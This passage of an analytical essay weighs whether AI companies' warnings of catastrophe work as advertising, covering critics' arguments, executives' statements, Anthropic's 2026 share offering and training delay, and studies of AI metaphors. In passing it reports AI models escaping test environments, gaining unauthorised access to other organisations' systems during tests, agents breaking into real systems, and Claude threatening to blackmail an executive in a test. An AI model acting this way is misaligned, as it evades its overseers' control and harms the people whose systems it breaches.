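Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer, who wrote *Why We Fear AI*, think that sceptics spend too much effort on showing that AI is a con. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, they list "declaring AI doomerism advertising" among approaches they find dangerously inadequate. They accept that there is plenty of hype and that people should correct false claims. They define hype as a promise that a tool can do something it can't, so calling something hype is a technical claim. But they believe that most of AI's harms would remain if the companies stopped exaggerating tomorrow.

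One of Blix and Glimmer's cases is the US State Department's "Catch and Revoke" programme, which uses AI to cancel the visas of non-citizens whose speech doesn't suit the government's foreign policy. The software is bound to flag some of the wrong people. Blix and Glimmer argue that these errors, which a sceptic would call a failure, serve the government's purpose, because people are more likely to keep quiet if nobody can tell who will be next.

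Facial recognition is more likely to misidentify Black people than white people, and these mistakes can lead to false arrests. In the version of their essay published by Liberal Currents as *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer write that even a system that never misidentified anyone would still help a police and prison system they consider racist. Critics who object only to the errors would have no reason to oppose such a system.

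Blix and Glimmer also usefully revise the advertising charge. When a company announces that its software will soon replace paralegals, it is advertising to investors but also threatening paralegals. The threat can work even if the software isn't as good as a paralegal. Blix and Glimmer compare it to IKEA furniture and fast fashion, which spread because they were much cheaper, though somewhat worse. An employer who can point to a cheap substitute can more easily hold down wages.

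Capability matters more here than these critics allow. IKEA's tables had to stand up, and a threat to replace paralegals loses much of its force once everyone knows that the software invents court cases. A sceptic who could prove this would help a union negotiator. The visa example supports the critics' view better, because a government can frighten people with software that chooses its targets almost at random.

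Blix and Glimmer want to call AI "a weapon in the hands of the powerful". This description doesn't exaggerate what AI can do, but it assumes that someone will stay in control of it, which people who fear losing control of AI deny. Blix and Glimmer dismiss that fear by saying that language models can't plot or scheme. That is also a technical claim, so they are still arguing about AI's capabilities.

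The sceptics can fairly answer that they already talk about power. In *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, Bender and Muldowney (2026) criticise the systems, the companies behind them and the governments "in the thrall of those companies". In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) says that even the name was a marketing term. John McCarthy and his colleagues coined it in a proposal for a 1956 summer project, partly to attract funding and partly to distance themselves from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics. Blix and Glimmer concede that most people who attack hype already know about the politics, so the disagreement is largely about emphasis.

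Kagan-Kans (2026) makes a different complaint about dismissal in *The left is missing out on AI*, and thinks the left has persuaded itself to hate, mock and ignore AI all at once, and so has ceded the debate about AI's future to the right. Blix and Glimmer don't ignore AI. They end their essay by recommending the language of the Luddites, who they say called the steam engine "a demon god of factory and loom". The insult is about what the engine did to the people who worked with it, and readers can understand it without thinking that a steam engine has a will.

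### From "criti-hype" to "transformative"

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*, were among the critics who used Vinsel's word, criti-hype, in 2023. In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in their AI Snake Oil newsletter, they applied it to the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause, because the letter helped the companies by depicting language models as much more powerful than they were.

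Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan answered each fear in the 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" with a more ordinary one. The letter warned of floods of propaganda, but they were more worried about people relying on chatbots for facts, and noted that CNET had found errors in 41 of 77 financial articles drafted with an automated tool. Where the letter asked whether machines should take all the jobs, they wrote about companies using artists' work without paying for it. They also thought hackers tricking an AI assistant into revealing personal data was a more pressing problem than the loss of civilisation.

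Even then, they didn't say the long-term dangers were imaginary. Techdirt quotes Narayanan calling the letter's questions about nonhuman minds "nonsense", but also quotes a tweet in which he described them as valid long-term concerns that people kept using to divert attention from present harms. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) said the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology, which is close to Blix and Glimmer's view.

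In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, and objected to treating it as "a separate species". Some readers took "normal" to mean unimportant. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that powerful technologies often have effects nobody predicted. Their main claim was that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when engineers develop it, so society has many chances to intervene.

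By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were openly calling AI transformative. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that the pace of change will depend on how slowly people and organisations adapt. They complain that many AI executives expect superintelligence to sweep every obstacle aside, and that some of the industry's strongest critics share this belief and therefore try only to slow the technology down. This is still recognisably Vinsel's complaint, but they also criticise people who want to preserve existing institutions exactly as they are. If someone says that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, it is correct to reply that clinical trials take years, but Kapoor and colleagues would then ask how to make the trials faster.

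Their view of AI has changed more than their view of society. In 2023 they dismissed "fever dreams about AGI", but now they want to measure progress towards AI that automates AI research. In a Substack note in September 2026, Narayanan warned that people could lose control of AI if this process ever ran as a closed loop without them. He thought it would be better to regulate such a loop than the amount of computing power a company uses. But they argued in 2023 that nobody could contain models that were cheap to build and ran on a laptop, and they still expect capable models to be widely available. Their preferred defence is resilience, a society's ability to absorb shocks and recover from them.

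The philosopher Dan Williams separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), he says it would be wrong to dismiss people who expect superintelligence as charlatans, since many are very well informed. Kapoor and colleagues have moved closer to such people's view of where AI is heading, but not of how fast. They see a "growing chasm" between open-ended work and tasks where success is easy to check, at which AI has improved rapidly. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. Narayanan accepts that agents may soon overcome these limits, so he bases his argument mainly on obstacles outside the AI itself.

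oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may well be so, but it is no better as a refutation than saying that companies profit from warnings, and the same response goes on to criticise the essay's arguments directly.

The escapes from test environments in summer 2026 are a more serious difficulty, because some risks arise before a company deploys a model for customers. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the remedy is better security around the tests, which is the kind of outside limit they recommend. They and people like Evan Hubinger still disagree about whether such limits would hold against a much more capable system.

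## Whether warnings of danger pay AI companies or cost them

If AI companies warn of danger because fear helps them sell AI, their warnings should come from different people, at different times, and to different audiences than if warning hurts their business. An executive may give the same speech in either case.

If warnings of danger work as advertising, one would expect companies to warn more when they are raising money, rivals to copy the warnings, and material for investors to feature the danger heavily. If they hurt business, one would expect executives to tone them down as their companies gain customers, hire lawyers and face regulators, and to tell investors no more about the danger than the law requires. The effect may also vary by audience, since a warning that attracts engineers could annoy a government.

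### Who warned first

Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the first "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Katja Grace, who studies predictions about AI, gives a personal history of the more recent worry in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*. In 2008 she tried to contact Eliezer Yudkowsky to ask why worrying about AI was a good use of a life. The next year, still not very convinced, she spent a few months with the people who did worry, about twenty of whom lived south of San Francisco, and argued with them a lot. DeepMind started later, in 2010, followed by OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. When Grace's team first surveyed AI researchers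 in 2016, the median estimate was already a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

Grace says people have nonetheless condescendingly told her that the executives invented the idea that AI is dangerous. One of her readers agreed that they hadn't, but thought the subject was convenient for them because it doesn't sound self-serving yet implies that AI is worth enormous investment. If talking about danger only hurt the companies, this reader would expect the heads of most leading ones to avoid it.

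Another explanation from the same reader is that people who think AI will matter a great deal are more likely to found AI companies. Worried people would then run these companies even if nobody had planned to use worry as marketing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fits this explanation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalls joining the field in 2014 and working on its risks by 2016, five years before Anthropic existed.

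### What executives said up to 2024

Most heads of the largest technology companies played down the danger. In 2016 an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord was overhyped. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told WIRED in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AI reaching human level. Sundar Pichai of Google was less dismissive, telling CBS that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology.

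Zuckerberg seems to have thought that warnings about AI were bad for business. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. This is better evidence than a public statement, since he was not trying to impress an audience.

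Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training large models, grew in value from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT's release. During that time its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told *The New Yorker* that AI was no different from how microwaves work. An AI company evidently does not need to frighten anyone to attract investors. Someone who thinks warnings of danger are advertising could reply that Nvidia's customers gave them, and that Nvidia gained when those customers raised money to buy chips.

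Sam Altman's warnings became milder over time, as the theory that warnings hurt AI companies predicts. In 2015, the year OpenAI was founded, he told a conference that AI would probably destroy the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies" (quoted in Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause*). In November 2023 he said he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct. His September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" did not mention extinction and named only one specific drawback, disruption to jobs.

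A cynic could explain Altman's move away from his 2015 warnings by OpenAI's changing needs. The company began as a non-profit that needed donors and idealistic researchers, so fear may have been useful at first and a nuisance once it had customers. Altman may equally have meant what he said in 2015 and then changed his mind, or come under pressure to sound cheerful. Either way, fear was not helping OpenAI much by 2024.

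Amodei published "Machines of Loving Grace", his most optimistic essay about how well things could go with AI, in October 2024, when Anthropic was trying hard to raise money. He wrote it partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer". The timing is some evidence against the claim that fear attracts investors.

### What changed in 2026

By 2026 Amodei was warning of AI's dangers while Anthropic raised money. In January he published *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), a 20,000-word essay on AI's risks, in which he wrote that people were "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings. Less than three weeks after Amodei's essay appeared, Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion.

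Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and on 4 June it published its report on AI that builds AI. Memorandum's *Anthropic's Billion-Dollar Contradiction* (2026) found the combination suspicious. The timing is less suspicious given that Anthropic was raising money or preparing to for most of 2026, so almost any warning that year would have come close to a deal.

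On 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he complained that Anthropic's support for regulation "gets us accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that several of his rivals publicly agreed with him, some the same day.

| Executive | Earlier position | September 2026 |
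|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Feared the end of the world in 2015, did not expect extinction in 2023 | Agreed that the industry should slow down |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Signed the 2023 statement on extinction | Agreed |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX and xAI | Had warned of extinction for about a decade | Agreed |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | "Not at all worried" in 2023 | Agreed |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Compared AI to a microwave in 2023 | Disagreed |

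Nadella is the most surprising person among those who agreed. If warnings bring in money, Microsoft may have noticed that Anthropic was benefiting from them. But executives also had new reasons to worry, because AI agents had broken into real computer systems that summer. The agreement therefore fits both theories.

Agreeing to slow down together also costs AI companies little. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, but if all of them slow down, each keeps its place and spends less on training. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that a costly race to build the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch. Huang, who might sell fewer chips if the industry slowed down, disagreed.

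Employees gave warnings as well as executives. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. Many of them probably owned shares that would lose value if governments used those methods. But the statement asked only for the ability to slow down later, so signing it cost them little at the time.

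### What Anthropic told its investors

On 26 October, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders. If Anthropic used warnings of danger to attract investors, this was the place to emphasise them.

The passage on extinction in Anthropic's S-1 begins "Concerns have been raised". According to the passage, people inside and outside the company are concerned that sufficiently advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence if its makers do not take appropriate precautions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, noticed the passive voice and concluded that the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" and trying to sound as normal as possible. Mowshowitz has long feared that AI will kill everyone, and would probably think most prospectuses understate the danger.

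Business reporters found the document alarming. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300 pages and thought they were perhaps the wildest any company had disclosed before going public. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, noted Anthropic's admission that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Although the prospectus was extreme compared with other companies' filings, it was milder than Amodei's own estimate that AI has a 10% to 25% chance of destroying humanity.

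The law explains much of this. A company selling shares must list serious risks, and investors can sue if it leaves one out. Anthropic's staff had discussed extinction in public for years, so its lawyers could hardly omit that risk. The State of AI, a website, argues that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" because it set the company apart from competitors, until the company had to disclose the risk in a securities filing. That may be right about the early years, but the filing doesn't look like an attempt to use the danger as marketing.

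Investors did hear about AI's power, though. By Mowshowitz's reading, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company claimed it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. Max Tegmark was harsher on the day of the offering, saying that AI leaders warn in public that this process could cause human extinction while boasting to prospective investors that it is their "competitive advantage". If he is right, these companies are promoting the ability they warn about, which fits the charge that their warnings are advertising. But a company that can tell investors directly how much money an ability will make has little need to hint at it by frightening the public.

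### The $81 billion offering

Anthropic sold 980 million shares on 19 November at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion. The price closed 17% higher that day. The headline of Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) continues, "Investors bought $81 billion of it anyway." Someone who believes the advertising charge would say that investors bought the shares because of the warning rather than despite it.

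The sale came about ten weeks after Coxon's warning and Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction. The timing doesn't show that the warnings brought in the money, because Anthropic had a lot else to offer. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than $16 billion, 14 times that of the same period a year earlier (Associated Press' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026)). Private investors had already valued it at $965 billion. In early June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) said it might go public at more than $1 trillion and attributed Anthropic's lead over OpenAI largely to its early focus on business customers.

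PitchBook (2026), a research firm that covers private companies, scored Anthropic 8.2 out of 10 that month on five ordinary business measures: the quality of its revenue, how efficiently it used capital, its governance, how well it could keep competitors out, and how far it depended on others for computing power. Revenue scored highest, because about 80% came from businesses and existing customers kept spending more. PitchBook did not score how frightening the models were, though someone who believes that warnings of danger work as advertising could say that fear had helped bring in some of those customers.

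SpaceX had raised even more, $86 billion, in June. The comparison is imperfect because Musk has also warned about AI and SpaceX owns an AI business. But SpaceX is best known for rockets, and it did not need to warn that they might end humanity to attract investors.

The warnings may even have reduced what Anthropic raised. David Sacks, an investor close to Donald Trump, said the offering "must be paused" until somebody had investigated Coxon's claims. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei that the risks needed more scrutiny before public investors took them on. *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (Combs, 2026) reports that protesters also left messages outside the company's headquarters. The sale went ahead, but it might have gone ahead at a higher price if Anthropic's staff had kept quiet, and there is no way to check.

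### Whether fear wins companies better laws

Warnings of catastrophe might also benefit companies by distracting lawmakers from present harms, as Kayser-Bril believes they did in Europe. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives saw how well the story worked and pushed ahead with it than that they planned this in a secret meeting. Some of them, including Musk, called for a moratorium on developing new language models in March 2023, but none of them stopped.

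Kayser-Bril also thinks Musk had done this before, in 2013, when he promoted the hyperloop, an imaginary system for sending passengers through tubes in capsules, to stop California's plan for a high-speed railway. If that was the aim, it didn't succeed, because California went on building the railway, though very slowly and at great expense.

Critics also often accuse AI companies of using fear to obtain rules that only rich companies can afford to follow. This conflicts with Kayser-Bril's account, in which the companies want as few rules as possible. A company could pursue both aims at different times, but if a critic counts every law and every missing law as a win for the industry, no evidence can contradict the critic's theory.

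California's SB 1047 is a better test. The bill, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have made developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. OpenAI's opposition supports Kayser-Bril's suspicion, since Altman had signed the statement on extinction a year earlier. But warnings of future catastrophe had also given the companies a new bill to fight, which is some evidence against the idea that the warnings were a strategy for avoiding laws.

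Anthropic's position in 2026 went well beyond voluntary rules. In the second of his essays on slowing down, Amodei called for a federal law that would require outside testing and let the government block a model's training or release. He also wanted states to be free to pass stricter laws and opposed weakening companies' liability for harm. The political scientist Karpf (2026) had argued in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the first essay's proposals had "the vague shape of a good idea" but failed in the details, because outside monitors can do little unless the state can punish companies. A power to block models partly answers this objection.

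A company's lobbyists may ask for different things than the company does in public. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays the accusation that Anthropic opposed independent agencies, protections for whistleblowers and enforcement before harm occurs while presenting itself as a supporter of oversight. Its lobbying record on the 2026 bills would be much better evidence than another essay by Amodei.

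### What fear costs

The US government may have imposed the largest cost so far. In June 2026, according to Parekh, it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. Officials may have been responding to what the models could do rather than to what the companies had said about them. Even so, a company could not expect to increase sales by persuading the government that its products were weapons.

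Anthropic warned investors that its views on safety might bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It also said that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay buying or not buy at all. That dispute began because Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Any lost sales would therefore result from the limits it set, and would be little evidence of what a company loses by predicting extinction.

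Warnings can also help people who want to sue or restrict a company, because they are evidence that the company knew of the danger. After Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence. He has cited such warnings, writing that "the very people building this technology admit" that it could threaten humanity's future. Three days before Anthropic's shares began trading, he praised California for suing OpenAI, which he said had knowingly built models without safeguards.

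In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was still 50% in 2025. Most of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, when newspapers reported the first big wave of extinction warnings. But ChatGPT came out in the same period, and people could have disliked it for other reasons, such as fear for their jobs or annoyance at false answers.

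In January 2026 Huang complained on a podcast that talk of the end of the world was scaring people away from investing in AI. He has an obvious interest in keeping investors cheerful, but his complaint still counts against the charge that the warnings are advertising, because few people would gain more than he would if they worked as advertising. Capital Brief says that AI's founders seem baffled when the public takes their warnings seriously. If they are, they may have expected the warnings to impress people without frightening them, in which case the warnings were a sales strategy that failed.

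### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November, eleven days after the offering, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay was for better security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff onto other work, including alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It had paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later ones.

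These look like costly signals, acts that are evidence of sincerity because someone insincere would lose a lot by doing them. Anyone can publish an essay about danger, but a company that only wants to look careful has a reason to avoid falling behind its competitors. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

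The AI Futures Project, a group that models how quickly AI may develop, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is so small because Anthropic did not stop its research, and its staff can keep improving their methods without the new training run.

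The 14-day wait could matter more because Anthropic would repeat it with every new frontier model. Lifland's group estimates that keeping to it throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that the same 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The paper uses the AI Futures Project's model, so its result does not independently support that model.

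The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He had thought Amodei was proposing to slow down to about 50, but revised that figure to 85 after reading about the 14 days.

These criticisms are about safety, and the two to three days are the time the world gains. Whether the delay is a costly signal depends on how much Anthropic loses, and a delay that does little for safety can still be expensive. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $1.3 billion a week. If releasing its next model six weeks late cost it 5% of its sales for six weeks, it would lose about $390 million. That is a lot to spend on looking sincere, but not much for a company with $131 billion on hand. The 5% is invented, and the loss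 could be far larger if customers left for a rival's better model and stayed there.

The pause on releases could become more expensive than the training delay because it holds back models that Anthropic could otherwise sell. The pause costs little while customers are content with the existing models, which Anthropic kept selling.

Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, relays a Reuters report that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of the delay. If investors reward a company for delaying, the gain may offset what the delay costs, which makes the delay weaker evidence of sincerity. But the shares had been volatile, falling below their offer price the week before, and one morning's rise is easy to over-interpret. Amodei had also announced other things at the same time, so investors may have been responding to those instead.

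Anthropic does not seem to have expected its investors to like the delay. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down the company's willingness to pay for safety, and he took it to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. About a month later, Anthropic announced that it was delaying alone. A company that believed caution would raise its share price would have had reason to tell investors about it before they bought shares.

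Amodei himself says that caution helps Anthropic recruit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that many people joined the company because of some responsible practice. He asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. He says that customers sometimes respond in a similar way. This commercial benefit depends on people thinking that AI is dangerous enough for the practice to matter. It supports the claim that a company can profit by appearing to be the safest, but it isn't evidence either way on whether the danger is invented.

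Earlier promises are a reason to be cautious about the new ones. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied its precautions to what its models could do, and some employees said it bound them to a mast. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that the first version already let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Anthropic then loosened the policy in several steps, each at a higher valuation. It may have done so out of greed or in response to competitors who had promised less. Either way, a promise that a company can rewrite is weak evidence of its intentions until keeping it becomes expensive.

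### Evidence that could settle it

Private presentations to investors would be better evidence than anything the companies have published. If Anthropic's bankers told fund managers that the extinction warnings proved how powerful Claude was, the advertising charge would have the evidence of intent it has lacked so far. If they mostly reassured fund managers about the warnings, the charge would be much weaker. Lawsuits such as California's against OpenAI may make internal messages public.

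OpenAI plans to go public in 2027, and readers will be able to compare its prospectus with Anthropic's. OpenAI's lawyers will have to mention extinction because Anthropic's did. If OpenAI also connects the danger to the value of its products, that would suggest it thinks fear attracts investors.

Share prices will also provide better evidence over time. A researcher could take the days on which Anthropic issued a warning and no other important news, and compare how its shares moved with how they would normally have moved given the rest of the market. If the shares repeatedly did better than expected, that would suggest investors value warnings, although the result from a single day, such as 30 November, could be chance. Once other companies' shares trade, the same method would show whether warnings help a company that is behind as much as one that is ahead.

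Customers may respond differently from investors, so researchers would also have to compare companies with similarly good models to see whether those that warn more win or lose business. Anthropic and Meta would be a poor comparison because their products differ so much.

Amodei has said that Anthropic will postpone its next training run beyond January if it needs to. If a competitor overtakes it in the meantime and customers start to leave, waiting will cost much more than it did in November, and outsiders will learn more from whether Anthropic still waits.

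## Whether monster comparisons change what people believe

The charge that monster imagery helps sell AI depends on the imagery making AI seem more powerful. Vinsel's complaint about wasted effort depends on dramatic talk drawing attention away from present harms. Researchers have tested parts of both claims, mostly on ordinary Americans rather than on investors or legislators.

### What people compare AI to

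Few people choose a monster when asked to describe AI. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked 12,933 Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like" between May 2023 and August 2024. They recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. About 1,000 people answered in each of twelve months, and the sample matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and education. The researchers kept 11,790 metaphors after exclusions, which included answers that seemed to be written by ChatGPT. A program sorted most of these into 50 clusters by meaning, and the researchers merged the clusters by hand into 20 groups.

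The most common metaphors were tools (such as calculators and Swiss Army knives) and brains, at about 10% each, followed by search engines at 9% and assistants and robots at 8%. Only about 6% were supernatural, with genies, wizards and fortune tellers at 4%, gods at 1%, and characters from folklore at 1%. Many of these beings were friendly, such as one participant's fairy godmother, but the folklore group included a few devils, and some of the robots came from *The Terminator*.

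The participants also said how far they trusted AI and how willing they were to use it. Those who compared it to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who called it a thief tended to trust it less. But the metaphors explained little of the variation in trust. Age, gender, ethnicity and use of AI explained 12% of it, and sorting people's metaphors into 20 groups explained only another 3%. The higher trust among people who compared AI to a god therefore seems to give only weak support to the charge that describing AI as powerful advertises it.

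How warm, competent and humanlike the metaphors sounded explained a further 6%. A language model scored each metaphor for competence by how close its meaning was to words people associate with competence. The participants were not asked how competent they thought AI was. People whose metaphors scored higher trusted AI more and were more willing to use it. But the scoring was rough, and the same method rated "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief" as warm.

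None of this shows that a metaphor changes anyone's mind. Someone who already trusts AI may call it a god for that reason, or a good experience with a chatbot may produce both the trust and the flattering comparison. The pattern is also hard to interpret because comparisons to a genie were especially common among women, who trusted AI less than men did, and among non-white participants, who trusted it more than white participants did. Cheng and colleagues say their data can't establish cause, but they advise people in the industry to be careful with figurative language and suggest that "tool" may be more accurate than "genie" or "god".

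During the study, which covered the months after the extinction warnings of spring 2023, the metaphors became warmer and more humanlike, but their competence scores fell by 8%. If the warnings raised the public's opinion of what AI could do, something else lowered it by more.

### Magic without power

People may be drawn to AI because it seems magical, even if they don't think it especially capable. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) gave 1,000 people a 17-question test on AI. People with lower scores found AI more magical, felt more awe at it and were more willing to use it. Yet they rated it as less capable than people with higher scores did, and they were more afraid that it would turn against humans or make them obsolete.

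According to the sales argument, AI that seems dangerous also seems powerful, and therefore useful and worth a higher price. These people wanted AI more without believing that it could do more, so if monster imagery sells AI, it may do so by inspiring awe, without convincing people that AI is more powerful or useful.

People who knew less about AI were both more afraid of it and more attracted to it. This recalls Jeffrey Jerome Cohen's idea that fear of the monster is a kind of desire, but fear doesn't seem to explain the attraction. When Tully and colleagues accounted for fear and perceived capability, the link between knowing little and wanting AI became stronger. They concluded that people wanted AI despite their fear, whereas Cohen thought fear was part of what draws people to the monster.

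Tully and colleagues suggest that companies aim their marketing at people who know little about AI and stress how magical it seems. Their evidence is limited, because they measured how magical AI already seemed to people but did not try describing it as more magical. The effect was also small. Each extra correct answer on the AI knowledge test was associated with a 0.04-point drop in willingness to use AI on a seven-point scale.

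### Experiments with frightening and humanlike descriptions

To find out whether a description changes beliefs, researchers need to randomly assign some people to read it and others not to. No one seems to have published such an experiment on comparisons of AI to golems, demons or shoggoths.

The closest study, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021), surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Some read that AI "could spell the end of humanity", some that it could solve many of the world's problems, some read both statements and some neither. They also saw either no picture or pictures representing Alexa and Siri, friendly household robots, or two robot villains from films, the Terminator and Marvel's Ultron. Then they said whether they supported developing AI, publicly funding research, and banning AI altogether.

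On a scale from 0 to 4, support for AI averaged 2.41 after the frightening statement, 2.50 after neither and 2.59 after the hopeful one. Only the difference between the frightening and hopeful statements was statistically significant. The pictures had no clear effect on their own. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who got the frightening statement with the villains, and highest, at 2.70, among those who got the hopeful statement with Alexa and Siri. If anything, the monsters made AI slightly less popular. This counts somewhat against the advertising charge but doesn't refute it, because people may oppose a technology because they think it is powerful, and Bingaman and colleagues didn't ask how powerful people thought AI was.

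Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, came closer to testing whether monster comparisons change what people believe. Between January and May 2026, they had 815 Americans with no training in computer science read several pages about AI. Most participants read neutral articles in either humanlike or plain wording. The humanlike version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made almost no difference to participants' views.

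Another 97 people read alarming articles, including one about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn of the dangers and one about a test in which Anthropic's Claude threatened to blackmail an executive. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing, but they were no more inclined overall to think that AI would match or replace doctors, teachers and other people. On that last question, Hou and colleagues report a Bayes factor of about seven in favour of no effect, meaning the results were about seven times more probable if the articles had made no difference than if they had.

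This counts against the idea that frightening people about AI makes them think it more useful, but it isn't decisive. The score combined what people thought AI would be able to do with whether they would prefer an AI doctor or teacher. If the articles made someone more impressed by AI but less willing to have an AI doctor, their score could have stayed the same. The results for the separate questions were inconclusive.

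A description can change beliefs if it makes a direct claim about what AI is. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed people short videos presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. In the first experiment, with 470 people, those who saw the companion video rated the models' abilities, such as reasoning and remembering, at 5.00 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.47 for everyone else. The effect appeared again nine months later with 604 new people. But people who saw the companion video trusted the models' answers less than those who saw the tool video (4.31 compared with 4.77), so the tool video would have been more useful to a company that wanted customers to rely on its product.

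The results of these two experiments may differ because one changed more than the other. Hou and colleagues changed the wording but kept the facts the same, while the companion video described the models as having intentions. A demon in a headline may be closer to the first experiment, and an essay arguing that AI is a demon may be closer to the second.

In the largest set of experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), frightening headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe. The rating rose by 0.28 on a five-point scale in one study and by 0.25 in another. For such headlines to help sell AI, they would also have to raise belief in its benefits, because those are what customers pay for. Hoes and Gilardi asked about benefits and published their data, so other researchers can check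 whether that belief rose.

### How to test a demon

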